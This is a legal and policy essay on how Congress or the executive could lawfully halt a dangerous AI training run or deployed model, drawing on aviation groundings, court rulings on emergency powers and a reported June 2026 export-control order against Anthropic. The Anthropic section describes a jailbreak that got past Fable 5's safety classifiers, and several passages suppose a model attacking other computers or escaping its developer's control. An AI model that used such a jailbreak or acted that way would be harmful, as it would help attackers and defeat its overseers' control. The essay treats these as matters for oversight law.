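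In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. An AI law could likewise let officials act when a company's safety procedures have broken down, because a breakdown is easier to prove than a prediction about what a model will do.

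The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the loosest threshold of the five. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Regulations and orders* requires only that the FAA Administrator be "of the opinion" that a safety emergency requires immediate action. The Administrator can issue the order without notice but must include findings of fact.

The FAA more often uses a separate power to suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, mechanics and airlines need. GAO found in *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998) that 3,742 of the cases the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997 had begun with an emergency order. More than three-quarters of these ended in a suspension or revocation. The FAA dropped fewer than 5 percent, and 52 (1.4 percent) ended in a reversal.

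These figures are encouraging, but most of the orders went to individual pilots, and a case about flying drunk is easier to prove than one about an AI model. Only 118 orders went to airlines, airports and other operators. Half of all the orders also came more than about four months after the FAA learned of the violation.

In 2000 Congress let certificate holders challenge the FAA's finding that an emergency exists. They have 48 hours to petition the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, and the board has five days to decide. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the order while the case continues. This would be a good rule for AI, but the AI Kill Switch Act leaves reconsideration to the Secretary who issued the order.

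An agency can also stop using such a power without any change in the law. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that immediate suspensions by the Drug Enforcement Administration fell during the opioid epidemic, from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to 9 in fiscal year 2014. Investigators told the Post that lawyers at headquarters had begun to demand more proof.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with an order that took effect immediately, after two crashes in less than five months. The first, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA told airlines to revise their flight manuals so that pilots would know how to respond if the plane pushed its own nose down. In December, an FAA analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed.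 The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

On Sunday, March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

On Monday, China grounded its 96 Boeing 737 MAX 8s (Fortune, *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8*, 2019). Chinese officials had very little evidence, but they pointed out that the two planes that had crashed were both new and had gone down during takeoff (DW, *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes*, 2019). The same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions and that it expected to require Boeing's software changes by April (FAA, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community*, 2019).

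On Tuesday, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to Sawt Beirut International's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. An FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, NBC San Diego reported. Some engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the plane, but senior officials chose to wait for detailed flight data. Other data suggested the two crashes were unrelated, according to Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*. That evening, European regulators suspended flights because a similar cause "cannot be excluded," according to EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019).

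On Wednesday, investigators learned from the wreckage how the Ethiopian plane had been configured just after takeoff. This evidence and better satellite tracking of the plane's path suggested that the two crashes might have a common cause. Boeing recommended a grounding the same day, Business Jet Traveler reported. President Trump announced the order, but the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, maintained that he alone had made the decision, according to Pillsbury's *US Senate Holds Hearing on B737 MAX*. More than 40 other countries had already banned flights, BloombergQuint reported in *Senators Zero In on Boeing Safety Feature Linked to Twin Crashes*.

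The law allowed the Administrator to act on an opinion on the first day, but the FAA waited because it was used to acting on detailed data. Elwell told senators that the agency's review of American flights had found no basis for a grounding (Elwell, 2019, in *The State of Airline Safety*). He also said that the United States and Canada were the first to ground the plane "with data," according to Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019). The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the wait fit the agency's usual process but called that process outdated, as Wallace reported.

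The FAA probably made a worse mistake after the first crash than in its three-day wait. After that crash, it had its own estimate of future crashes but relied on pilots to cope, which was a much larger risk. A 25 percent chance of an accident in 60 days is about half a percent a day, so the risk over the three days was about 1.4 percent, and it fell as other countries grounded their planes.

Still, an AI agency that insisted on complete data might never act, because AI may have no equivalent of a flight recorder. Applying Europe's reasoning to AI would lead officials to act too readily, because they can rule out almost nothing about a new model.

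### How the planes returned to service

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) grounded the planes with no end date. Planes already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly without passengers for storage, repairs or testing. An AI halt order needs a similar exception, because engineers can't find out what is wrong with a model, or test a repair, if nobody may run it. The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions, which could permit supervised tests.

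The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding. It had proposed a list of repairs in August and taken public comments. It then approved Boeing's new design and required every existing plane in the American fleet to match it before flying again. Airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). The software changes had seemed weeks away in March 2019, but in June FAA test pilots found another fault in the flight computer. An AI company might also underestimate how long a fix would take.

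Regulators don't always need to know exactly what went wrong before they lift an order. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and Perez notes that neither this order nor the 737 MAX order required the accident investigation to finish before flights resumed. The 787 returned after about three months, before investigators had established why the batteries failed. Boeing had modified the battery system, enclosing each battery in a steel box that would contain a fire. An AI company might be able to show that a model could no longer reach outside computers, even if no one yet understood why it had attacked them.

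### Why the hearing can come later

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts have long made an exception for urgent dangers. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterward.

The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), about a man who lost his disability benefits before he had a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

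- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would help
- what the government gains by acting without them, including lower costs

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required inspectors to stop surface mining immediately if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. Mine operators argued that the standard was too vague and that inspectors had closed mines by mistake. The Court upheld the law because its criteria were specific enough to control inspectors and because operators could get prompt review. It reasoned that mistakes occur in any regulatory program, so a few wrong orders did not make the procedure unconstitutional.

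The later hearing has to be prompt, however. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted the immediate suspension of a horse trainer after his horse failed a drug test, but ruled against New York because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed regulators up to 90 days to hear and decide the case of a suspended bank official. A grand jury had already indicted that official, which meant it had found reason to believe he had committed a crime.

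A court would probably accept the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders if the danger was urgent. But no grand jury or other independent body would have examined the evidence against the model, so the case for an early outside check is stronger than it was in *Mallen*. The AI Kill Switch Act lets companies go to court immediately, but it doesn't guarantee a hearing on the order itself, so judges might have little evidence to review.

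The cost to a company could be large. If a training run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 45 days would cost $216 million, although the company might use them for other work. A mistake is also fairly likely because experts disagree about how to test an unfinished model. Under *Mathews*, both points favor more safeguards.

Training runs often last weeks or months, so officials would sometimes have a day or two to hear from the company before ordering a halt. They would have a better reason to order the halt first if the model was already attacking other computers during training, or if the company might move the weights out of reach.

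### When a closed business can claim compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but a business that regulators close usually gets nothing. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to stop work so that miners would take more essential jobs. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners no compensation, partly because it had not taken possession of the mines. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had seized to prevent a strike.

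If the government has not taken possession of the property, courts usually consider how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a compensation claim by an egg producer whose sales the government had restricted over salmonella.

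An AI company would probably lose a claim over a temporary halt, but its claim would be much stronger if officials seized its weights or used its chips. If the company proved that the order was a mistake, it would get the order lifted but would not usually win damages, because federal law shields many discretionary decisions from suits for damages.

Congress could still compensate developers for a halt. A reasonable rule would cover the cost of idle computers, but not lost profits, when a reviewer finds the government lacked adequate evidence. If the money came from general funds, the agency would not have to weigh a justified halt against its own budget.

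### What would work for a training run

Congress could easily copy the procedure of acting at once, recording the reasons and holding a prompt hearing, but it would have more trouble copying the institutions behind it. According to Elwell, the FAA had spent five years certifying the 737 MAX, with 297 test flights. It had an approved design to amend and rules for deciding whether the amended design was safe. An airline that ignored the grounding could also lose its certificate. AI companies have no equivalent license, so an AI law would have to rely on fines, criminal penalties and court orders.

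Licensing did not ensure that the FAA understood the 737 MAX, either. The agency let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure pointed out in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a plane Boeing and the FAA considered compliant had crashed twice within five months. An AI license based mainly on the developer's own tests could fail in the same way.

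Supporters of a halt law can argue that a narrow order needs much less regulatory apparatus than a licensing system does. Officials would need to show only that one model presented a particular danger, whereas licensing would require them to decide whether every new model was safe enough. Similarly, a mine inspector who finds gas in one tunnel does not have to certify the rest of the mine to close that tunnel.

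This reply is persuasive about stopping a model but much less so about restarting one. A short order could expire unless the government proved that the danger remained. A longer halt would require someone to judge whether a repair had worked, and the agency would need many of the experts and tests that a licensing system requires. The FRONTIER Act's rule that every order include the conditions for ending it would reduce this problem if officials named a specific fault to fix. Railroad law similarly requires an emergency order to include standards and procedures for getting relief from it, under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Emergency authority*.

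A halt order should also cover what happens to the unfinished model. Companies save copies during training so they can resume after an interruption, and an intruder could steal one while the run is paused. In 2013, after firefighters shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes, an unattended freight train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules for securing parked trains. AI companies would similarly need to lock up the saved copies and keep security staff on duty.

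An order against the whole industry would be harder to defend than one against a single model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department soon issued another moratorium with much the same effect. The FAA had a better reason for grounding the Boeing 737-9 in 2019. Both crashes involved the 737-8, but the two planes had nearly identical designs. An AI agency could use the same reasoning to halt several models built from the same weights, but it would need separate evidence against a competitor's model.

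## How courts have treated stretched emergency powers

Judges can overturn emergency actions that the legislature never clearly authorized. In the best-known American example, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills to avert a strike.

### The steel mills and Jackson's three categories

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was due to start within hours, and Truman believed a steel shortage would endanger the troops. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day. The government therefore kept the mills until June 2, when the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6 to 3.

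In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court found that no statute authorized the seizure. The Court noted that two laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the procedure in one "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Congress had also considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labor emergencies in 1947.

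Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the answer is uncertain.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb."

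Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. A president who halted an AI model today without relying on any statute would probably be in the zone of twilight. The FRONTIER Act would remove much of that uncertainty by authorizing officials to act through its procedure and making that procedure exclusive, so an official who bypassed it would be defying Congress.

A failed bill could leave the president in a weaker legal position than no bill. If Congress voted down a power to halt AI, a company's lawyers could cite that vote, just as the steel companies' side could cite the 1947 vote. A bill that died in committee would be much weaker evidence that Congress had refused the power.

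### Two state courts and the nondelegation doctrine

Wisconsin law lets the state health department take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases." On April 16, 2020, its head, Andrea Palm, ordered residents to stay home and nonessential businesses to remain closed until late May. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted 4 to 3 on May 13 to strike down almost all of the order. The majority held that such broad wording did not authorize Palm to confine everyone in the state and close businesses.

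In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, the court also held that Palm should have used the state's procedure for emergency rules, which takes at least about two weeks (Henning and Grosz 2020). This holding would matter little for an order against one AI company, because Wisconsin exempts orders to "specifically named" persons from rulemaking. Federal law also distinguishes orders from general rules. But a halt to all training above a certain size would look much more like a rule, so Congress should specify whether it could take effect immediately.

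Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on two laws for her COVID-19 emergency powers. One, from 1976, limited an emergency to 28 days unless the legislature extended it. The legislature extended the emergency only to April 30, 2020. Whitmer ended it that day and immediately declared a new one. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), all seven justices agreed that she could not get around the deadline this way.

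The other law, from 1945, had no deadline. It let the governor issue reasonable orders she considered necessary "to protect life and property" until she declared the emergency over. The court held, 4 to 3, that this law violated the state constitution. The majority applied the nondelegation doctrine, which bars legislators from handing their lawmaking power to the executive without standards to guide its use. The majority reasoned that broader and longer-lasting powers require more precise standards. The dissenters replied that the 1945 law's standards were as precise as the subject allowed.

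The dissenters' argument is reasonable for a law meant to cover every kind of emergency, since nobody can list every emergency in advance. It is weaker for an AI law, because the drafters know which technology the law covers and roughly what they want officials to be able to stop.

Federal courts apply the nondelegation doctrine far more leniently. Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle," and the U.S. Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. It rejected another challenge in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test, but for now a federal halt law would probably survive such a challenge. The greater risk is that judges would interpret a vague law narrowly to avoid the constitutional question, as the Wisconsin majority did with Palm's powers.

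Like Whitmer in Michigan, Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers responded to a time limit on emergency powers by declaring new emergencies. State law limited a governor's emergency to 60 days unless the legislature extended it. Evers let his first declaration expire in May 2020, then declared new emergencies over the same pandemic in July and September. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the later declarations unlawful in *Fabick v. Evers* (2021). An AI law should therefore state whether officials may issue a second order based on the same danger.

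### The major questions doctrine

In recent cases about federal emergency powers, the U.S. Supreme Court has relied more on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for actions of vast economic or political significance. Judges are especially suspicious when officials claim a sweeping new power under an old law.

In September 2020, the CDC used its 1944 quarantine law to ban many evictions nationwide. The law allows rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease, and the CDC argued that evicted tenants would move in with other people and infect them. The Supreme Court ended the ban on August 26, 2021, by a vote of 6 to 3. The law then lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court thought the general words covered only measures of that kind. The majority also reasoned that if the CDC could ban evictions, it was hard to see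 what it could not do. Congress would have to "specifically authorize" a ban, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

This reasoning could make it harder to stop a training run under the AI Kill Switch Act. A court could read the bill's list of actions as narrowly as the list that included fumigation, and allow only steps similar to those listed.

The Court used the doctrine against two more of the Biden administration's COVID-19 measures, both times by 6 to 3. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had used a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" to require large employers to make their workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The rule covered 84 million people. The majority saw COVID-19 as a risk of daily life rather than a workplace hazard. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Secretary of Education had tried to cancel about $430 billion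 in student debt under a law that let him "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

President Trump's tariffs were a much larger test. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president "regulate . . . importation" during a national emergency caused mainly by a foreign threat. From February 2025, Trump used it to impose tariffs on most imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Court reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name any law in which the power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

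The majority split over why the words had to be so clear. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency laws from it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less in future, noting that Barrett now describes it as just a way of reading statutes in context.

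Levin may be underestimating the doctrine's remaining support, because the three dissenters did not abandon it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), and he also wanted an exception for foreign affairs. So six justices might still require clear statutory language before letting an agency shut down a major American AI service. The government would no doubt reply that such a shutdown was a matter of national security, and the Court has not settled how the doctrine applies there.

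### When courts let emergency measures stand

On the day it blocked the vaccine-or-test rule, the Court voted 5 to 4 in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) to allow a vaccine requirement for health workers. The administration had relied on a law that lets it set conditions "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients at hospitals that take federal money. The majority noted that officials had long used this power to control infections in hospitals. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh voted to block the vaccine-or-test rule and allow the health-worker requirement, and their votes decided both cases.

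Early in the pandemic, most judges deferred to officials. In April 2020, Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the governor's order closing businesses that he did not consider "life-sustaining." The next month, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 not to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials need broad latitude when the science is uncertain. The science is usually uncertain with AI too.

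The Court has even upheld emergency action that went beyond a statute's words. To end the Iran hostage crisis, the government agreed to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court found that IEEPA did not authorize the suspension but allowed it anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. In 2026 the justices called that ruling "exceedingly narrow," so a president could not count on it to defend an AI halt.

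The measures that survived mostly resembled things the same officials had done before. No agency has a history of halting AI models, but a new statute could make up for that. In the eviction, student-loan and tariff cases, the Court objected that officials had found a surprising power in an old law. That objection would not apply if Congress passed a law to halt dangerous AI and the government used it for that purpose.

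### How long the measures lasted

| Measure | Start | Ruling against it | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | June 2, 1952 | 55 days |
| Wisconsin stay-at-home order | April 16, 2020 (issued) | May 13, 2020 | Up to 27 days |
| Michigan orders after the legislature's deadline | April 30, 2020 | October 2, 2020 | 155 days |
| Eviction ban | September 4, 2020 | August 26, 2021 | About 50 weeks |
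| Vaccine-or-test rule | November 5, 2021 | January 13, 2022 | 10 weeks, but suspended for about 6 |
| Student-debt cancellation | August 2022 (announced) | June 30, 2023 | Never took effect |
| IEEPA tariffs | February 2025 | February 20, 2026 | Just over a year |

Courts stopped the student-debt plan before the government had canceled any loans, and suspended the vaccine-or-test rule a day after its publication. The steel seizure and the tariffs took effect quickly. Both stayed in force after lower courts ruled against them, because judges suspended those rulings during the appeals. By the time the tariffs were finally struck down, the government had collected more than $200 billion, which it had to start refunding. Trump also reimposed some of them under other laws.

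The CDC's eviction ban stayed in force even after most Supreme Court justices seemed to think it was illegal. In June 2021, four justices voted to block it. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he joined the remaining four in leaving the ban in place because it was due to end within weeks. The CDC let it expire on July 31 and reimposed it three days later, and the Court then blocked it.

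Like the steel seizure, an AI halt order would take effect at once, so a company could lose months of development even if it won its case. If 100,000 of its chips sat idle at $2 an hour each, a halt as long as the steel seizure would cost the company $264 million, and one as long as the eviction ban would cost about $1.7 billion. An official who expected to lose in court might issue the order anyway to gain time. Congress could reduce that temptation by requiring a court to rule on any request for a stay within a few days.

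### Writing a law that would survive

Congress should name artificial intelligence in the law and list stopping a training run and stopping a deployed model among the permitted actions. The FRONTIER Act already covers both actions. Naming the power matters more than limiting every detail of its use. In 1976, the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under a law that let the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. In 2026, it distinguished that law from IEEPA partly because IEEPA's wording was much narrower.

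Limits still help show that Congress meant to grant the power. Roberts pointed out that laws authorizing tariffs usually come with caps, deadlines or investigations. One such law allows a tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days. IEEPA has nothing comparable, and Congress can end an emergency under it only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so automatic expiry is a much stronger check on an AI halt order than requiring Congress to cancel it.

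Suppose the Secretary of Commerce orders a company to stop a training run, and the company sues. The Secretary might be relying on a vague clause like this one:

> In an emergency, the Secretary may take any measures necessary to protect the public from dangerous technology.

The company would argue that the clause does not mention AI, and that the same words would let the Secretary close a car factory or a phone network. That argument defeated the eviction ban, and it would probably work here. Michigan's court might strike down such a clause because its only standard is "necessary" and it has no time limit. A federal court would be more likely to keep the clause and rule that it does not cover training runs.

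Now suppose that Congress had written this instead:

> If the Secretary finds in writing that training or running a named AI model is likely to kill at least 50 people before its developer could prevent it, the Secretary may order the developer to stop for up to 60 days. The Secretary may not issue another order based on the same facts unless Congress authorizes it by law.

The company could no longer argue that Congress had not considered the question. The clause specifies the danger, the minimum harm, the target and the length of the order, so a nondelegation challenge would be weak even under Michigan's approach. Its last sentence would stop the Secretary from doing what Whitmer and Evers did. The company's best remaining argument would be that the facts did not support the finding, which is the question a court should examine.

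The specific clause would not cover a model that was likely to wreck the banking system without killing anyone. Congress could add that danger by name. A catch-all phrase such as "or any similar threat" would cover more dangers, but it would also bring back some of the uncertainty that the clause was meant to remove.

### Does halting a model restrict speech?

An AI company could also argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train models, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model's help. They doubt that courts would protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read as an argument.

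Their main precedent on weights is weak. In a 1999 encryption case, a federal appeals panel protected source code, which programmers write, but did not extend that protection to the machine-readable version. The full court later withdrew the opinion.

The better reply is that the government may restrict speech incidentally for an important reason unrelated to the message. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States, although about 170 million Americans used it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted the government's concern about China collecting users' data. The government could make a similar defense of an order to halt a model that was breaking into other computers, but not of an order to halt one for its political answers or to bar engineers from publishing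 their research.

### Why these rulings are a loose guide

Justices' votes have depended partly on which president's policy was before them. In the eviction, vaccine-or-test, student-loan and tariff cases, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against the government every time. The Democratic appointees supported Biden in the first three and opposed Trump in the fourth. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh did the reverse. The cases differed enough that this pattern could reflect honest legal disagreement, but any prediction of how the Court would rule on an AI halt should take into account which president ordered it.

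A single appointment can also change the law. Six months after refusing to block California's limits on churches, the Supreme Court blocked New York's, again by 5 to 4. New York's limits were stricter, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett had also replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in the meantime.

These cases are also an unusual sample. They reached high courts because the measures affected millions of people and the law was doubtful. Most emergency orders never get that far. A judge might see an order against one unreleased model as more like the closure of a mine than a national ban on evictions. If the model already had hundreds of millions of users, the company could argue much more strongly that halting it was a major question.

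Jackson, in *Youngstown Jackson Concurrence*, expected cases in the zone of twilight to turn on "the imperatives of events" more than on abstract theories of law. Events would matter less under a clear statute, but they would still matter. Few judges would suspend a halt order over a doubtful phrase in the law if a model was visibly shutting down hospitals, but the same phrase could decide the case if the only evidence was a test result that the company disputed.

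## Existing federal powers and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

A president who wanted to halt a frontier AI model today would have to use a law written for another purpose. The most likely candidates are IEEPA (the emergency law behind President Trump's tariffs), section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, and export control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. Congress wrote all three mainly with foreign enemies in mind, so they are least effective against an American company that trains a model in the United States.

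### Powers that require an emergency

During a national emergency, IEEPA lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or foreign nationals. The threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from abroad, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

Foreign hackers who used an American model would meet that test. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and in 2023 President Biden relied on that declaration to order rules that would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. But if the danger was that a model would escape its developer's control in California, the president would struggle to call it a foreign threat.

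The transaction must also involve a foreign party. A president could perhaps forbid a developer to sell subscriptions abroad until its model had passed a safety evaluation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A training run by American staff on American machines involves no foreign party. The government might argue that a foreign shareholder has an interest in the company's property, but the Supreme Court would probably be skeptical after its ruling against the tariffs. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials," such as books and films, and it is unclear whether model weights or a model's answers would count.

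Under Section 606(c), a president who has proclaimed a war or national emergency may shut down radio stations, whether or not a foreigner is involved. The power also covers any device that emits certain radio frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles." Congress added the device clause in 1951 because it worried that enemy bombers would follow American signals to their targets. Computers emit such frequencies, so a lawyer could argue that the clause covers a data center running a model that can help with navigation. The Institute for Law & AI considers this use unlikely and says it would be unprecedented. It would also face the objection that defeated the eviction ban.

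A neighboring clause lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only during a war or a threat of war. Officials might use it to cut a data center off from the internet. That would stop outside customers from using a model, but a training run inside the building could continue.

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report safety tests. The act might in theory also let a president order a company to put other work first, but presidents have mostly used such powers to speed up production.

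### Export controls and "is informed" letters

The government can use export control law without an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes a list of what it controls. It can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company. In August 2022 the bureau sent one to Nvidia, which then needed a license to ship certain advanced chips to China and Russia.

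Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents.

Rozenshtein explains that model weights fit export controls best because they are the technology itself. If Commerce controlled a model's weights, a Canadian engineer on a work visa would need a license to handle them in a California office. The Biden administration wrote a rule that controlled some weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

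Export controls fit remote access less well, because a customer who types a question into a model receives an answer but never the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that using software over the internet is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. That theory might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it doesn't easily justify blocking the whole model.

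A wholly domestic training run involves no export. Commerce could still slow one by requiring a license for the weights, which would keep the many foreign researchers at American AI companies away from the work. A company could continue the run with its remaining staff.

Export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, so they work poorly against a company that plans to publish its weights, even though publication would be the hardest step to reverse.

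| Power | Weights sent abroad | Remote access from abroad | Foreign employee in the United States | Wholly domestic training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Probably, unless weights are "informational materials" | Probably, with the same exception | Arguably | No |
| Section 606 | No | Only by closing a data center or, in wartime, its connections | No | Only on a strained reading |
| Export control law | Probably, unless already public | Disputed | Probably for weights, disputed for ordinary use | No |

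### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was available to the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation and blocked requests that might help a hacker.

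Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organizations for an earlier version, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the June 9 release and the government had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

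On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy had mentioned the problem on a White House call about another matter, and officials there encouraged him to tell Bessent.

At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

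Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, "until further notice." He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone, though the letter did not require it to cut off Americans.

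The order stopped access to two finished models, Fable and Mythos, but left Anthropic free to train a successor. The terms that Bloomberg quoted cover exports and transfers of the two models, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. The company's foreign employees could not use Fable or Mythos, which may have slowed its research.

Foreign users lost the models without warning. A British member of Parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that a week before the cutoff, President Trump issued a memorandum saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. His administration then cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to protect their own systems.

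### What evidence did each side have?

Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger, so most of the public evidence comes from what the two sides said afterward. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make Fable usable as a cyberweapon. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

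Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, someone had asked Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, which people who defend computer networks do every day. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

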